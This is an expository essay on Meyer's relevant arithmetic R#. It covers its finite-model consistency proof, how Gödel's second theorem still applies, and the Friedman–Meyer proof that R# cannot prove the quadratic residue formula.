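The proof is finitary in Hilbert's sense. A formula contains finitely many symbols, its variables range over n numbers for any modulus n, and it has one of three values, so its value can be calculated in finitely many steps. Modulo 2, a formula with ten nested quantifiers requires checking at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of numbers. Anyone given a supposed proof of 0 = 1 in R# can calculate the value of each line and will find the mistake at or before the last one.

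The argument shows how to check any one of the infinitely many possible proofs, without treating them as a completed collection. It doesn't assume that the axioms are true of the ordinary numbers or use Gentzen's induction up to ε₀.

The same proof covers any system that adds to R# axioms that count as true in the same models, such as mingle, A → (A → A), which never gets the value F. It also covers R##, whose extra rule infers ∀xA(x) from the infinitely many premises A(0), A(1), A(2), .... In arithmetic modulo 2, A(0) and A(1) are enough to infer ∀xA(x).

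Meyer claimed that the proof also survives the addition of any truths of classical arithmetic. These are sentences without →, and there is a short argument that all the true ones count as true modulo n:

1. Move every "not" inward until it applies only to equations. This doesn't change the value of the sentence.
2. A true equation between numbers holds modulo n, so it is B.
3. A negated equation is never F, because no equation is T.
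4. "And", "or" and the quantifiers produce a value that counts as true whenever they would produce a truth about the ordinary numbers. If a number k makes "for some x, A(x)" true, for instance, the remainder of k makes it count as true modulo n.

So someone could add Fermat's Last Theorem to R#, or every true sentence of PA's language at once, and 0 = 1 would still be unprovable. Step 4 is not finitary, because it refers to truth about infinitely many numbers. But for any particular new axiom and modulus, one can calculate the axiom's value instead of relying on the general argument. Axioms that contain → need a separate check, and some stronger relevant arithmetics have such an axiom that fails in all these models.

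### Why the proof does not work for PA

PA's main rule, modus ponens for ⊃, can lead from formulas that count as true to one that does not. The equation 0 = 0 has the value B, which counts as true. The formula 0 = 0 ⊃ 0 = 1 is short for "0 ≠ 0 or 0 = 1". Since 0 ≠ 0 is B and 0 = 1 is F, the formula takes the higher value, B. Applying modus ponens to these two formulas gives 0 = 1, which is F.

The same difficulty appears in the axioms. Meyer obtained PA from R# by adding one axiom scheme, A → (C → A), which makes anything established follow from everything else. Let A be 0 = 0, which has the value B, and let C be 0 ≠ 1, which has the value T. Then C → A is T → B, which is F, and the full formula is B → F, which is also F.

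If we drop the value B and keep only true and false, arithmetic modulo n satisfies all of PA's axioms except the one that 0 is not a successor, as Meyer and Mortensen note. A classical mathematician therefore has to either accept a structure in which that axiom fails or keep B and accept a logic in which a classical rule fails.

If every theorem of PA is true of the ordinary numbers, then every theorem of PA still counts as true modulo n. But 0 = 1 isn't true of the ordinary numbers, so anyone who accepts that assumption has already accepted that PA is consistent, and the models add nothing. They are more useful for individual classical proofs. Slaney observes that every proof in R# is also a classical proof, so a classical mathematician has the same guarantee for any proof that uses only steps R# allows.

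### Inconsistent arithmetics as a subject

Meyer first used the finite models to show that formulas were unprovable. In their 1984 paper, Meyer and Mortensen studied the models for their own sake. For each modulus, the sentences that count as true form an arithmetic. For any sentence, this arithmetic contains the sentence, its negation, or both, and a computer can always determine which.

The paper also gives axioms for each one. For modulus 3, it is enough to add to R# the mingle axiom, the equation 0 = 3, and the statement that 0 = 2 and 0 = 1 imply each other. Every sentence is then provably equivalent to 0 = 1, 0 = 0 or 0 ≠ 1, which have the values F, B and T respectively. Gödel's first theorem doesn't rule out such a complete set of axioms, because it applies only to consistent systems and these arithmetics are inconsistent.

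Other truth tables distinguish between more false equations. Meyer and Mortensen tried longer chains of values, for example the integers from −3 to 3, where 0 and above count as true. Modulo 16, they could give 0 = 16 the value 0, 0 = 8 the value −1, 0 = 4 and the equations with the remaining even numbers the value −2, and the equations with odd numbers the value −3. In this model 0 = 4 implies 0 = 8, but not conversely. In RM3 modulo 16, both equations have the value F and are therefore equivalent.

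A prime modulus allows no such grading, because of a fact about divisors that goes back to Euclid. R# proves that 0 = i and 0 = j, used together, imply 0 = d, where d is the greatest common divisor of i and j. For instance, it proves 0 = 6 → (0 = 10 → 0 = 2). Doubling the first equation gives 0 = 12, and subtracting 10, which the second equation allows, gives 0 = 2. If the modulus is a prime p, then 0 = p counts as true. The greatest common divisor of p and any smaller positive number j is 1, so 0 = j implies 0 = 1, and all the false equations take the same lowest value.

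In all of these chains, given any two statements, at least one implies the other. Meyer and Mortensen wanted a model without this feature and found one by applying their ten-valued table to arithmetic modulo 105 (3 × 5 × 7). In this model, 0 = 15 does not imply 0 = 21, nor does 0 = 21 imply 0 = 15. They checked the table with Slaney's programs on a DEC-10 computer and left open which other moduli allow such a model.

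They also used a finite model to show that R# doesn't prove a version of Fermat's Last Theorem written with →. For cubes, it states that x³ + y³ = z³ → (x = 0 or y = 0 or z = 0). If x, y and z are all 3, then modulo 9 the equation 27 + 27 = 27 is B, since 9 divides all three numbers, but 3 = 0 is F. The implication is therefore F and unprovable in R#, although the version with ⊃ is true. Writing "if" as → can thus make a true statement about numbers unprovable in R#.

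*Alien Intruders* extends the method to infinite models. PA has nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. Meyer and Mortensen take one of these extra numbers, n, and work modulo n with six truth values. In the resulting model of R#, all the ordinary numbers remain distinct, so this one model refutes every false numerical equation. However, it doesn't provide the finitary consistency proof Hilbert wanted, because the construction starts from a model of PA and so presupposes that PA is consistent.

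Meyer and Mortensen asked why logicians accept those sprawling models of PA but not arithmetic modulo n, which appears in the first pages of any algebra textbook, as models of the natural numbers. Slaney is less sure that the finite models are an advantage. He notes that R# has an axiom that 0 is not a successor, but nothing in the logic prevents 0 from being one anyway. This is a weakness in a theory of the natural numbers, but the consistency proof depends on it. If R# could infer 0 = 1 from 0 = x′, arithmetic modulo n would not be a model for any n greater than 1, because 0 is a successor there and 0 = 1 is false.

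## How Gödel's second theorem still applies to R#

The finite models give 0 ≠ 0 the value B, which counts as true, so they can't show that R# is free of contradictions. If PA is consistent, no other finite model can show this either. R# proves 0 ≠ 0 exactly when PA is inconsistent, so a finite model that ruled out 0 ≠ 0 would let PA prove its own consistency.

In *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, Meyer connects the two systems by translating PA into R#. Here f stands for 0 ≠ 0, and A, C and D stand for formulas.

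### Translating PA into R#

PA and R# share the arrow-free formulas, which are those that don't contain →. For every arrow-free formula A, PA proves A exactly when R# proves "A or f".

Suppose first that R# proves "A or f". PA proves every arrow-free theorem of R#, so it proves "A or f" too. PA also proves 0 = 0, which is the negation of f, so it proves A.

For the other direction, we turn a proof in PA into a proof in R# by adding "or f" to every line and filling in the steps between the lines. Two facts about R# make this possible.

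- **Every contradiction implies f.** We saw that R# proves A → (not-A → f). Since "A and not-A" implies both A and not-A, R# also proves (A and not-A) → ((A and not-A) → f), and contraction shortens this to (A and not-A) → f.
- **0 = 0 implies every theorem.** We also saw that R# proves D → (0 = 0 → D) for every formula D. If D is a theorem, modus ponens gives 0 = 0 → D.

A line in a PA proof is either an axiom or the result of one of three rules.

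Anderson and Belnap proved that the first-order form of R contains every arrow-free law of classical logic. R# also proves the arithmetical axioms with ⊃ in place of →, because A → C implies A ⊃ C. If A is a theorem of R#, so is "A or f".

**Modus ponens for ⊃**, which relevant logicians call γ, infers C from A and "not-A or C". It is the rule that fails in the finite models. Adding f as an alternative to each premise gives "A or f" and "not-A or C or f". By R's distribution axiom, these together imply "(A and not-A) or (A and C) or f". The first alternative implies f and the second implies C, so "C or f" follows.

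The generalization rule infers "for all x, A(x)" from A(x). Given "A(x) or f", R# can use this rule to infer "for all x, (A(x) or f)". Since f doesn't contain x, a quantifier axiom of R then moves f outside the quantifier, which gives "(for all x, A(x)) or f".

**Induction.** PA infers A(x) from A(0) and A(x) ⊃ A(x′). The induction rule of R# needs → in the second premise, but here we have only "not-A(x) or A(x′) or f". We therefore apply the rule to the longer formula E(x), defined as "(A(x) or f) and 0 = 0". E(0) is a theorem. E(x) implies 0 = 0, which implies every theorem, including the second premise. E(x) also implies "A(x) or f", and the reasoning for γ then gives "A(x′) or f". So R# proves E(x) → E(x′), induction gives E(x), and "A(x) or f" follows.

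Slaney calls the modified version of γ the rule γf. It is derivable in R#, which means that its conclusion can be derived in R# from its premises, whether or not those premises are theorems. The original γ is not derivable, but it could still have been admissible, which would mean that applying it to theorems of R# yields only theorems.

### Contradictions in R# and in PA

Let A be f. By the translation, PA proves f exactly when R# proves "f or f", which is equivalent to f. PA proves f exactly when PA is inconsistent, and R# proves f exactly when it proves some formula and its negation. So R# is negation-consistent exactly when PA is consistent.

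The translation also shows what would happen to R# if someone found a contradiction in PA. PA would then prove 0 = 1, and the translated proof would end with "0 = 1 or f". R# proves 0 ≠ 1, so in R# the equation 0 = 1 implies f, and both alternatives lead to f. R# would therefore prove f and every negated equation, true or false, which would make its negative theorems worthless. The argument from finite models doesn't assume that PA is consistent, so R# still would not prove 0 = 1, and its sums would remain correct.

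Gödel's second theorem now applies to R# in three steps:

1. Suppose R# proves the arithmetical sentence "f is unprovable in R#". PA then proves this sentence too.
2. The translation only rearranges finite lists of formulas, so PA can formalize it. PA therefore proves that if f is unprovable in R#, then 0 = 1 is unprovable in PA.
3. PA then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem PA is inconsistent.

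So R# can't prove its own negation consistency unless PA is inconsistent, in which case R# is too. Weakening the sentence to "f is unprovable in R#, or f" does not help, because PA could still infer the first alternative. Meyer accepted this and warned readers who expected a proof of negation consistency that "exactly the same barriers" exist in R# as in PA. The consistency of PA, and therefore the negation consistency of R#, can still be proved using Gentzen's induction up to ε₀.

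### Does R# prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable?

Gödel's argument does not prevent R# from proving the weaker claim that R# never proves 0 = 1. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "G is unprovable in R#". If R# proves G, it also proves that G is provable, so it proves a contradiction and therefore f. PA could then derive 0 = 1 from the contradiction, but in R# the argument stops at f, because modulo 2 the formula f → 0 = 1 has the value of B → F, which is F. So Gödel's method does not turn a proof that 0 = 1 is unprovable into a proof of G.

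Meyer claimed that R# does prove this. According to the abstract of *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, the consistency proof is elementary enough to be formalized in R#, and in his published 1976 summary Meyer wrote that one can prove within R#, "in the natural way", that its equations are reliable. Neither work contains the derivation. Ferguson and Priest report that every known copy of Meyer's two long typescripts breaks off early. Meyer promises a proof of absolute consistency in both typescripts, but neither contains even an informal one. Slaney repeats that the methods are "representable inside the system", but gives no details.

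The claim is correct, however, and the surviving typescript has most of what a derivation needs.

The first step is to formalize the finite-model argument in PA. In arithmetic modulo 2, a procedure that always stops calculates the value of any formula once its free variables have values. PA can describe this procedure and prove, by induction on the number of lines in a proof, that every line of every proof in R# counts as true. PA also proves that 0 = 1 has the value F, so it proves that 0 = 1 is unprovable in R#. We can't formalize the corresponding argument about PA in PA itself, because it would refer to truth for the ordinary numbers, and Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of PA defines truth for all of PA's sentences.

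The translation then shows that R# proves "0 = 1 is unprovable in R#, or f". Meyer called the extra "or f" a hedge, and the next step is to remove it.

We saw that in R# every equation implies 0 = 0 and f implies every negated equation. Longer arrow-free formulas divide in the same way, so that each of them either implies 0 = 0 or follows from f:

- **Not.** If A implies 0 = 0, then not-A follows from f. If A follows from f, then not-A implies 0 = 0.
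- **And.** "A and C" follows from f if both parts do. If one part implies 0 = 0 instead, then so does the whole formula.
- **Or.** "A or C" follows from f if either part does. If both parts imply 0 = 0, then so does the whole formula.
- **Quantifiers.** "For all x, A(x)" and "for some x, A(x)" behave like A(x).

Meyer turned this into a mechanical test, which treats every equation in a formula A as false, ignores the quantifiers, and calculates A's truth value. If the result is true, A follows from f, so "A or f" implies A and the "or f" can be dropped. R# therefore proves every theorem of PA that passes the test.

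Many familiar theorems pass. One is that no number greater than 1 divides two consecutive numbers. Another is that if xy = 0, then x = 0 or y = 0, where "if" is ⊃. The theorem that every number is the sum of four squares does not pass, since it is an equation with quantifiers in front. The translation gives only "every number is the sum of four squares, or f".

R# can prove the sentence "0 = 1 is unprovable in R#" if the sentence is written in a suitable form. By a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution in the natural numbers exactly when R# proves 0 = 1. PA can prove this equivalence. The sentence can then be written as the claim that this equation has no solution, which is a negated equation preceded by "for all". PA proves this claim by the finite-model argument, so R# also proves it, without "or f".

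Meyer seems to have been working toward a similar result. On the last page of the surviving typescript, he chose a formula for provability in R# that attaches "or f" to each equation. He had already shown that PA and R# prove exactly the same formulas of that kind, so he needed only one more short step to reach the internal consistency statement. The "or f" is easy to overlook inside his provability formula, and the version with a polynomial equation does not need it.

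The method works for any false equation. For example, R# proves that 2 + 2 = 5 is unprovable in R#. Unlike R#, PA can't prove that any formula is unprovable in PA, if PA is consistent. But R# can't prove that 2 + 2 ≠ 4 is unprovable in R#, unless PA is inconsistent. Since f implies 2 + 2 ≠ 4, a proof that 2 + 2 ≠ 4 is unprovable would also show that f is unprovable.

R#'s proof that 0 = 1 is unprovable in R# should not reassure anyone who doubts R#. If R# proved a contradiction, it would prove f, and with it every formula that passes Meyer's test, true or false. Those formulas include the claim that 0 = 1 is unprovable in R#, but also the false claim that 0 = 0 is unprovable in R#. The assurance comes from checking the finite-model argument and finding it correct. Formalizing the argument in R# adds only that it needs no assumptions beyond those of R#.

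### What Meyer repealed

Meyer claims to repeal Gödel's second theorem, but he accepts the mathematical result that PA has a formula expressing its own consistency and can't prove that formula. His "philosophical correction" is to deny that PA is the system whose consistency people needed to prove, and to propose R# instead. In 1996 he wrote, more mildly, that the finite models remove "much of the sting" from the theorem.

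Meyer was right to object to one common statement of the theorem. Textbooks and encyclopedias often say that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Meyer pointed out that Gödel originally used "consistent" to mean that some formula is unprovable. R# has enough arithmetic, is consistent in that sense, and proves that it is. So the common statement is false without a further condition on the logic, such as that a contradiction implies every formula.

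Meyer also disliked the conclusion about mathematics that people drew from the theorem, that a set of methods can be shown to be reliable only by using a method outside the set. R# can be shown to be reliable about equations without an outside method, but a proof that it is negation-consistent needs something that PA lacks.

A sceptic might object that R# is just PA without its main rule, and that removing a rule makes any system safer. Meyer knew that the logician Georg Kreisel had noted something similar about certain systems without cut, a rule that lets a proof use a lemma and then discard it. These systems also escape Gödel's restriction in one sense. They are easy to prove consistent, but it is hard to prove that adding cut would yield no new theorems. Meyer answered that omitting cut looks artificial, whereas R# keeps modus ponens for a genuine implication. In his view, logicians should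 never have treated "not-A or C" as an implication.

The answer has some force, since R# can reproduce every proof in PA with "or f" attached. But the difficult part remains difficult. For theorems of R#, being allowed to use γ amounts to being allowed to drop "or f":

- If γ is admissible, then from "A or f" and 0 = 0, which is not-f, R# can infer A.
- If dropping "or f" is admissible, then from A and A ⊃ C, R# can infer "C or f" by the derivable rule γf, and then C.

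If γ were admissible, R# could not prove f. From f, R# can infer "0 = 1 or f", and γ would then let it infer 0 = 1, which the finite models rule out as a theorem. A proof that γ is admissible would therefore also prove that R# is negation-consistent and that PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, it can't formalize such a proof. Meyer did prove γ admissible for a stronger system with an infinitary rule, but his proof was not finitary, and he conceded that Gödel's theorem still applies.

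Meyer also argued that "not" in PA falls so far short of the English word that PA may be unable to express its own consistency, and that nobody expects a system to prove what it can't express. This argument counts equally against R#. Meyer himself showed that if R# is negation-consistent, it leaves infinitely many true sentences of the form "A is not provable" unproved. If that kind of failure disqualifies PA's consistency sentence, it also disqualifies the R# sentence meant to express that 0 = 1 is not provable. Meyer said he would not linger over the issue and would take a rather orthodox view. He was wise to do so, because without that view his own internal proof would not be about consistency.

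Meyer also extended Gödel's construction beyond negation. Assuming that PA is consistent, for any way of forming a new formula from A, such as A → "every number is even", there is a sentence A for which R# proves either both A and the new formula or neither. In this example, R# can't prove both, because modus ponens would then give "every number is even", which has the value F modulo 2. So it proves neither. Such cases didn't concern Meyer, since an implication and its premise may both be false. He thought "not" was special because we expect either A or not-A to be true. The distinction is reasonable, but it attributes the problem to our expectation of completeness, which R# already fails to meet by Gödel's first theorem. Meyer didn't dispute the first theorem and thought it was the more important limitation.

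Whether Hilbert's programme survives depends on what proving 0 = 1 unprovable was meant to establish. In *Arithmetic Formulated Relevantly*, the other of his two long typescripts, Meyer points out that 0 = 1 is the formula Hilbert's programme aimed to show unprovable. Showing this rules out every contradiction in Hilbert's systems, but not in R#, where a contradiction need not imply 0 = 1. Hilbert wanted to justify the use of classical negation in reasoning about the infinite, and Meyer's proof does this only for the positive equations that such reasoning produces.

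More recently, Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, challenges the usual reading without changing the logic. He keeps classical PA and accepts Gödel's proof, but argues that Gödel's consistency sentence, "for all x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", is stronger than consistency. In nonstandard models of PA, "for all x" also covers the extra numbers, which never code real proofs. Artemov replaces the sentence with an infinite list, one sentence for each ordinary number n, stating that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. He proves the list with what he calls a selector proof, a computable function that turns each n into a PA proof of the corresponding sentence, together with a single PA proof that the function always succeeds. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2024) gives such a proof for PA and formalizes it in PA. The mere existence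 of a selector proof is weak evidence, though, because a function could check whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1, return the calculation if it doesn't, and use explosion to prove the required sentence if it does. Artemov replies to a similar worry by saying that the informal proof of consistency must be convincing in its own right, and that formalizing it only checks which assumptions it uses. The same is true of Meyer's internal proof. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of uniformity, of which Gödel's theorem rules out only one, the single universal sentence. Meyer keeps the single sentence and changes the logic, so his result covers 0 = 1 in R#, while Artemov's covers every contradiction in PA but proves consistency only as a list.

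Ferguson and Priest distinguish the conservative case for R#, that it models mathematical reasoning better than PA, from the radical case, that it corrects an injustice to Hilbert. They count the repeal claim as radical and warn that it comes close to the theses of "Cantor cranks", amateurs who believe they have refuted Georg Cantor's work on infinity, though Ferguson and Priest don't think Meyer was a crank.

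Weber (2021), in *Relevant Arithmetic and Mathematical Pluralism*, asks whether relevant arithmetic is one legitimate practice among many or a rival to classical arithmetic. He thinks it is unlikely to describe how mathematicians reason, now or in the past, so it may be most acceptable to a pluralist, who allows several arithmetics. He leaves open whether it could guide a single, reformed arithmetic in the future.

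The pluralist reading makes R# easier to accept but largely undoes the claimed repeal of Gödel's second theorem. If PA is also a legitimate arithmetic, its consistency is still worth proving, and Gödel's theorem still limits how it can be proved. Meyer's correction works only if R# replaces PA, and for that R# must prove the ordinary theorems of number theory without "or f" attached. In 1976 Meyer did not know whether it could.

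## The theorem of classical arithmetic that R# cannot prove

In *Whither relevant arithmetic?* (1992), Friedman and Meyer found a theorem of PA about square numbers that R# cannot prove. Their argument uses the complex numbers, in which 0 is a successor but induction still holds.

### What Meyer hoped for

When Meyer announced R# in 1976, he hoped that every theorem of PA would be a theorem of R# as it stood, without "or f". The only obstacle was that R# lacks γ, the rule for inferring C from "A or C" and "not-A". If γ were admissible, every line of every proof in PA would be a theorem of R#.

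He had reason to be optimistic. Wilhelm Ackermann made γ a basic rule of the 1956 system from which relevant logic grew. Anderson and Belnap dropped it to get their logic E, a close relative of R, and Anderson then asked whether γ might still be admissible in E "by a sort of lucky accident". Meyer and J. Michael Dunn proved in 1969 that it is, and their proof also works for R (Øgaard and Standefer 2025, *Failures of γ*). The rule is also admissible in RQ, the first-order logic underlying R#, and Meyer had a proof for R##, which adds the infinitary ω-rule to R#.

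Slaney explains that relevant logicians expected this because they think classical logic is right about "not", "and" and "or", and wrong only about implication. But adding axioms to a logic produces new theorems that γ can take as premises, so a rule that is admissible in the logic can fail in a theory built on it.

### A formula about squares

Friedman's formula goes by the name QRF, for "quadratic residue formula":

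For all x there is a y such that, for all z, there are a and b with a(2x + 1) + b(y − z²) = 1.

Here a and b may be negative. The equation au + bv = 1 holds for some a and b exactly when no number greater than 1 divides both u and v. If the equation holds, any common divisor of u and v also divides au + bv, which is 1. The converse is Bézout's identity. QRF therefore states that for every odd number m we can choose y so that, for every z, y − z² shares no factor greater than 1 with m.

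For m = 15, y = 2 works. If 2 − z² shared a factor greater than 1 with 15, then 3 or 5 would divide it, so z² would leave remainder 2 on division by 3 or by 5. But squares leave only remainders 0 and 1 on division by 3, and 0, 1 and 4 on division by 5. For example, if z = 3, then 2 − z² = −7, and 1 × 15 + 2 × (−7) = 1.

A number y can differ from every square modulo 15 and still fail. For example, no square leaves the remainder 7 on division by 15, but y = 7 fails because 7 − 1² is 6, which shares the factor 3 with 15. The theorem also needs m to be odd. If m is even, no y works, because taking z = y makes y − z² even, so it shares the factor 2 with m.

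### Why PA proves it

The proof is by induction on the odd number m. Any y works for m = 1. For a larger m, let p be a prime that divides m, and let k = m/p. Then k is a smaller odd number, so some y₀ works for k.

1. Some remainder n on division by p is not the remainder of any square. The remainders 1 and p − 1 have squares with the same remainder, and they are different because p is at least 3. So the p possible remainders yield at most p − 1 different remainders when squared, and at least one is left over.
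2. If p divides k, then m and k have the same prime factors, so y₀ works for m too.
3. If p does not divide k, the Chinese remainder theorem provides a y that leaves the same remainder as y₀ on division by k and the remainder n on division by p. No prime factor of k divides y − z², by the choice of y₀, and p doesn't divide it either, by the choice of n.
4. So y − z² shares no prime factor with m, and Bézout's identity gives a and b.

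PA can carry out this whole proof. The proof relies throughout on the order of the numbers, as when it counts remainders or moves to a smaller k. That order depends on the axiom that 0 is not a successor, which keeps 0 from being smaller than itself.

### Removing the subtraction

The variables of PA and R# stand for natural numbers, and neither system has a minus sign. To state QRF in their language, we can write the two multipliers as differences, a − c and b − d, and move every negative term to the other side:

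For all x there is a y such that, for all z, there are a, b, c and d with a(2x + 1) + by + dz² = 1 + c(2x + 1) + dy + bz².

In the example with m = 15, y = 2 and z = 3, we can take a = 1, b = 2 and c = d = 0. The equation is then 15 + 4 = 1 + 18.

QRF is now a single equation with quantifiers in front, so it is strictly positive, meaning it contains only equations, "and", "or" and quantifiers. Meyer's test for dropping "or f" treats every equation as false, and QRF fails it. The translation from PA therefore shows only that R# proves "QRF or f".

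The finite models can't settle whether R# proves QRF, because every true sentence without → counts as true in all of them. Modulo 3, for example, x = 1 makes 2x + 1 equal to 0, and the equation reduces to b(y − z²) = 1. Even then, y = 2 works, because no square equals 2 modulo 3. This means 2 − z² is always 1 or 2, and both have a multiple equal to 1. To make QRF fail, we need a model in which 2x + 1 can be 0 and every number has a square root.

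### The complex numbers as a model

The complex numbers have the form r + si, where r and s are real numbers and i² = −1. Every complex number has a square root.

Friedman and Meyer weaken PA slightly, to a theory called P+ that is true of the complex numbers. For their argument, we can take P+ to be PA without the axiom that 0 is not a successor. P+ keeps classical logic and induction for every formula. The dropped axiom is false of the complex numbers if the successor of x is x + 1, because 0 is then the successor of −1. The other axioms for successor, addition and multiplication hold by ordinary algebra.

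It is less obvious that the complex numbers satisfy induction. The induction axioms require that if A(0) holds, and A(x + 1) holds whenever A(x) does, then A holds of every complex number, even i and −1/2, which are not reachable from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. Induction holds because the language of arithmetic cannot define the set of reachable numbers within the complex numbers.

Tarski showed that every formula built from equations, addition and multiplication is equivalent, over the complex numbers, to one without quantifiers. For example, "for some y, xy = 1" is equivalent to x ≠ 0. Once we fix the values of any other variables, a formula A(x) without quantifiers combines polynomial equations in x using "not", "and" and "or". Each equation holds either for every x or for finitely many. So the set of numbers that satisfy A is either finite or contains all but finitely many complex numbers,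 since "not", "and" and "or" preserve this property.

Suppose that A(0) holds and that A(x + 1) holds whenever A(x) does. Then A holds for 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is infinitely many numbers, so it can fail for only finitely many. If it failed for some number c, it would also fail for c − 1, since otherwise it would hold for c. For the same reason it would fail for c − 2, c − 3 and so on, which is infinitely many numbers and so impossible. So A holds for every complex number.

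The integers, the rational numbers and the real numbers could not replace the complex numbers here, because induction fails in them. In each, "x is the sum of four squares" holds of 0, and of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, but not of −1. It does hold of −1 in the complex numbers, because −1 = i².

QRF fails in the complex numbers at x = −1/2, where 2x + 1 = 0. The equation becomes b(y − z²) = 1. Every complex y has a square root, and if z is that root, the equation becomes 0 = 1. So no y works for this x, and P+ does not prove QRF. In PA, 2x + 1 cannot be 0 because it is the successor of 2x, and PA has the axiom, missing from P+, that 0 is not a successor.

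### From P+ to R#

R# has the axiom that 0 is not a successor, so we still have to show that this axiom can't help R# prove QRF. If we drop the axiom, which is the only negative one, and remove negation from the logic, we get the system that Slaney (2022) calls R#+ in *Models of Relevant Arithmetic*.

In 1986 Meyer and Igor Urbas proved that negation is never needed in R# to prove a formula without negation. As Ferguson and Priest (2021) summarize the result in *Robert Meyer's Publications on Relevant Arithmetic*, every such theorem has a proof that uses no axiom containing negation. The rest of the argument takes four steps:

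1. Suppose R# proves QRF. QRF contains no negation, so R#+ proves it too.
2. Replace every → in that proof with ⊃. The logical axioms of R#+ become laws of classical logic, its arithmetical axioms become axioms of P+, and modus ponens for → becomes modus ponens for ⊃, which P+ allows.
3. QRF contains no →, so the last line of the proof is unchanged, and P+ proves QRF.
4. But every theorem of P+ is true of the complex numbers, and QRF is not.

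So R# does not prove QRF. The rule γ is therefore not admissible in R#, since it would yield QRF from the theorems "QRF or f" and 0 = 0. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether PA is consistent.

A more direct proof uses three truth values and doesn't need the result about negation. The variables of R# range over the complex numbers, and the logic is RM3. As in the finite models, true equations have the value B and false ones have the value F. The axioms of the logic and the basic axioms of arithmetic hold for the same reasons as before. The axiom that 0 is not a successor has the value T (true only) at every number except −1, where it has the value B.

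To verify induction, we use two sets: the numbers at which A(x) counts as true and the numbers at which it has the value T. A classical formula about the complex numbers can define each set, so each is finite or contains all but finitely many numbers. If A(x) → A(x + 1) counts as true for every x, the value of A never falls from x to x + 1. By the same reasoning as for P+, each set is then either empty or contains every number. So A has the same value everywhere, and induction holds. Every theorem of R# therefore counts as true, but QRF has the value F.

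In this model f has the value B, so a contradiction counts as true. A contradiction must also count as true in any other model that refutes QRF, as long as "A or C" counts as true there only when A or C does. Since "QRF or f" is a theorem, f must count as true if QRF doesn't, and 0 = 0 counts as true as well. By contrast, Slaney notes that every formula the logic R fails to prove has a consistent countermodel that meets this condition on "or".

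Weber leaves open the possibility that relevant arithmetic could replace the classical kind. Someone who wants that could ask whether the refutation of γ is relevantly valid, since the argument about complex numbers is classical. R# can at least prove that QRF is unprovable in R#. PA can prove this because Tarski's method of removing quantifiers is mechanical and PA can verify that it works. R# can then prove it too, if the claim is written with a polynomial equation, as with the unprovability of 0 = 1.

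### What R# still proves about squares

R# can prove QRF for any particular odd number. For 15, it proves by induction that every z has the form 15q + r, with r between 0 and 14. Ordinary algebra then provides the multipliers for each r. If z = 15q + 3, for example, the equation holds with y = 2, b = 2 and a = 30q² + 12q + 1. The same method works for every other odd number, but R# can't prove the general law. Similarly, if PA is consistent, it can prove each numerical instance of its Gödel sentence but not the sentence itself.

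R# also proves a general theorem very close to QRF: for every odd m there is a y such that, for all z, no number greater than 1 divides both m and y − z². We can write this using only negated equations, "and", "or" and quantifiers. For instance, "no number greater than 1 divides m" becomes "for all d and k, m ≠ (d + 2)k". The theorem therefore passes Meyer's test, and R# proves it without "or f".

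So R# can prove that m and y − z² have no common factor greater than 1, but it can't prove that some combination of them equals 1. A classical mathematician takes this step using Bézout's identity, which implies that either the two numbers have such a factor or some combination of them equals 1. Inferring the second alternative from the falsity of the first is an application of γ.

R# proves every theorem of PA that passes Meyer's test, so any that it cannot prove must fail the test. Some theorems that fail are still provable in R#, including x + y = y + x. The theorem that every number is the sum of four squares also fails, but it holds in the complex numbers, so Friedman's argument doesn't show that R# lacks it.

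QRF is awkward for Meyer's view that people reason through negation to reach positive facts. Negation works this way in PA, where the axiom that 0 is not a successor helps to prove QRF. But Meyer and Urbas proved that in R#, negation never helps to prove a formula that doesn't contain it.

### How serious the loss is

Logan and Leach-Krouse (2021), in *On Not Saying What We Shouldn't Have to Say*, argue that it would be acceptable for R# to lack a theorem of PA if the theorem were unimportant. But they read QRF as Gauss's theorem that for every odd prime p, some number is not a quadratic residue modulo p, meaning that no square leaves the same remainder as that number when divided by p. They think any decent theory of arithmetic has to include this theorem, and conclude that R# is "indecent".

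They are right that QRF belongs to ordinary number theory, since it makes no reference to proofs or codes and is not contrived. But R# does prove Gauss's theorem as they word it. The claim that y is not a quadratic residue modulo p consists of negated equations, so the theorem passes Meyer's test. R# does not prove the positive version, in which a combination of two numbers equals 1.

I don't think this is a small loss, though, because mathematicians treat the two versions as interchangeable. Someone who has shown that two numbers have no common factor expects to write down the equation on the next line. In R# they would need a separate proof, and no such proof exists for QRF.

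Others have judged the result less severely than Logan and Leach-Krouse. Ferguson and Priest say it isn't clear how much the result damages R#, let alone relevant arithmetic in general, and point out that Meyer later proved interesting things about R#. Slaney calls the failure of γ disappointing but thinks relevant logicians could perhaps learn to accept it. He is more worried about extending R# to fractions.

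Meyer took the result harder, and in 1996 he called R# "even less satisfactory" than PA as a formal arithmetic. His judgment follows from his view that arithmetic comes before logic. On that view, if mathematicians have a sound proof of a fact about numbers and the logic blocks it, the fault must lie with the formal system. The 1992 paper had already concluded that "simply grafting the first-order Peano postulates into R has failed".

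Øgaard and Standefer's account of γ helps to explain what went wrong. They propose that the admissibility of γ tests whether a logic is coherent. They think that when a logic proves "not-A or C", the formula should behave like an implication, even though relevant logicians deny that it is one. A logic that also proves A should therefore prove C. They admit that they can't yet say precisely why.

Øgaard and Standefer's examples show that γ can fail even in a logic stronger than R, such as RM3. RM3 has the law "A or (A → C)". If A is not-(D → D), this becomes "not-(D → D), or not-(D → D) → C". Since D → D is also a law, γ would give not-(D → D) → C. But that formula has the value F when D has the value B and C has the value F. Øgaard and Standefer attribute the failure to the axiom that produces the disjunction, here "A or (A → C)".

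They apply the test only to logics, and they warn that a logic can pass it while a theory built on that logic fails. R# is such a theory, since γ is admissible in R. They look for the source of the disjunction anyway. The disjunction is "QRF or f", and to prove QRF, PA needs the axiom that 0 is not a successor. In PA, this axiom rules out the case in which 2x + 1 is 0. In R#, that case leads only to f, which remains as the second alternative. So the fault seems to lie in combining this axiom with R, rather than in R itself.

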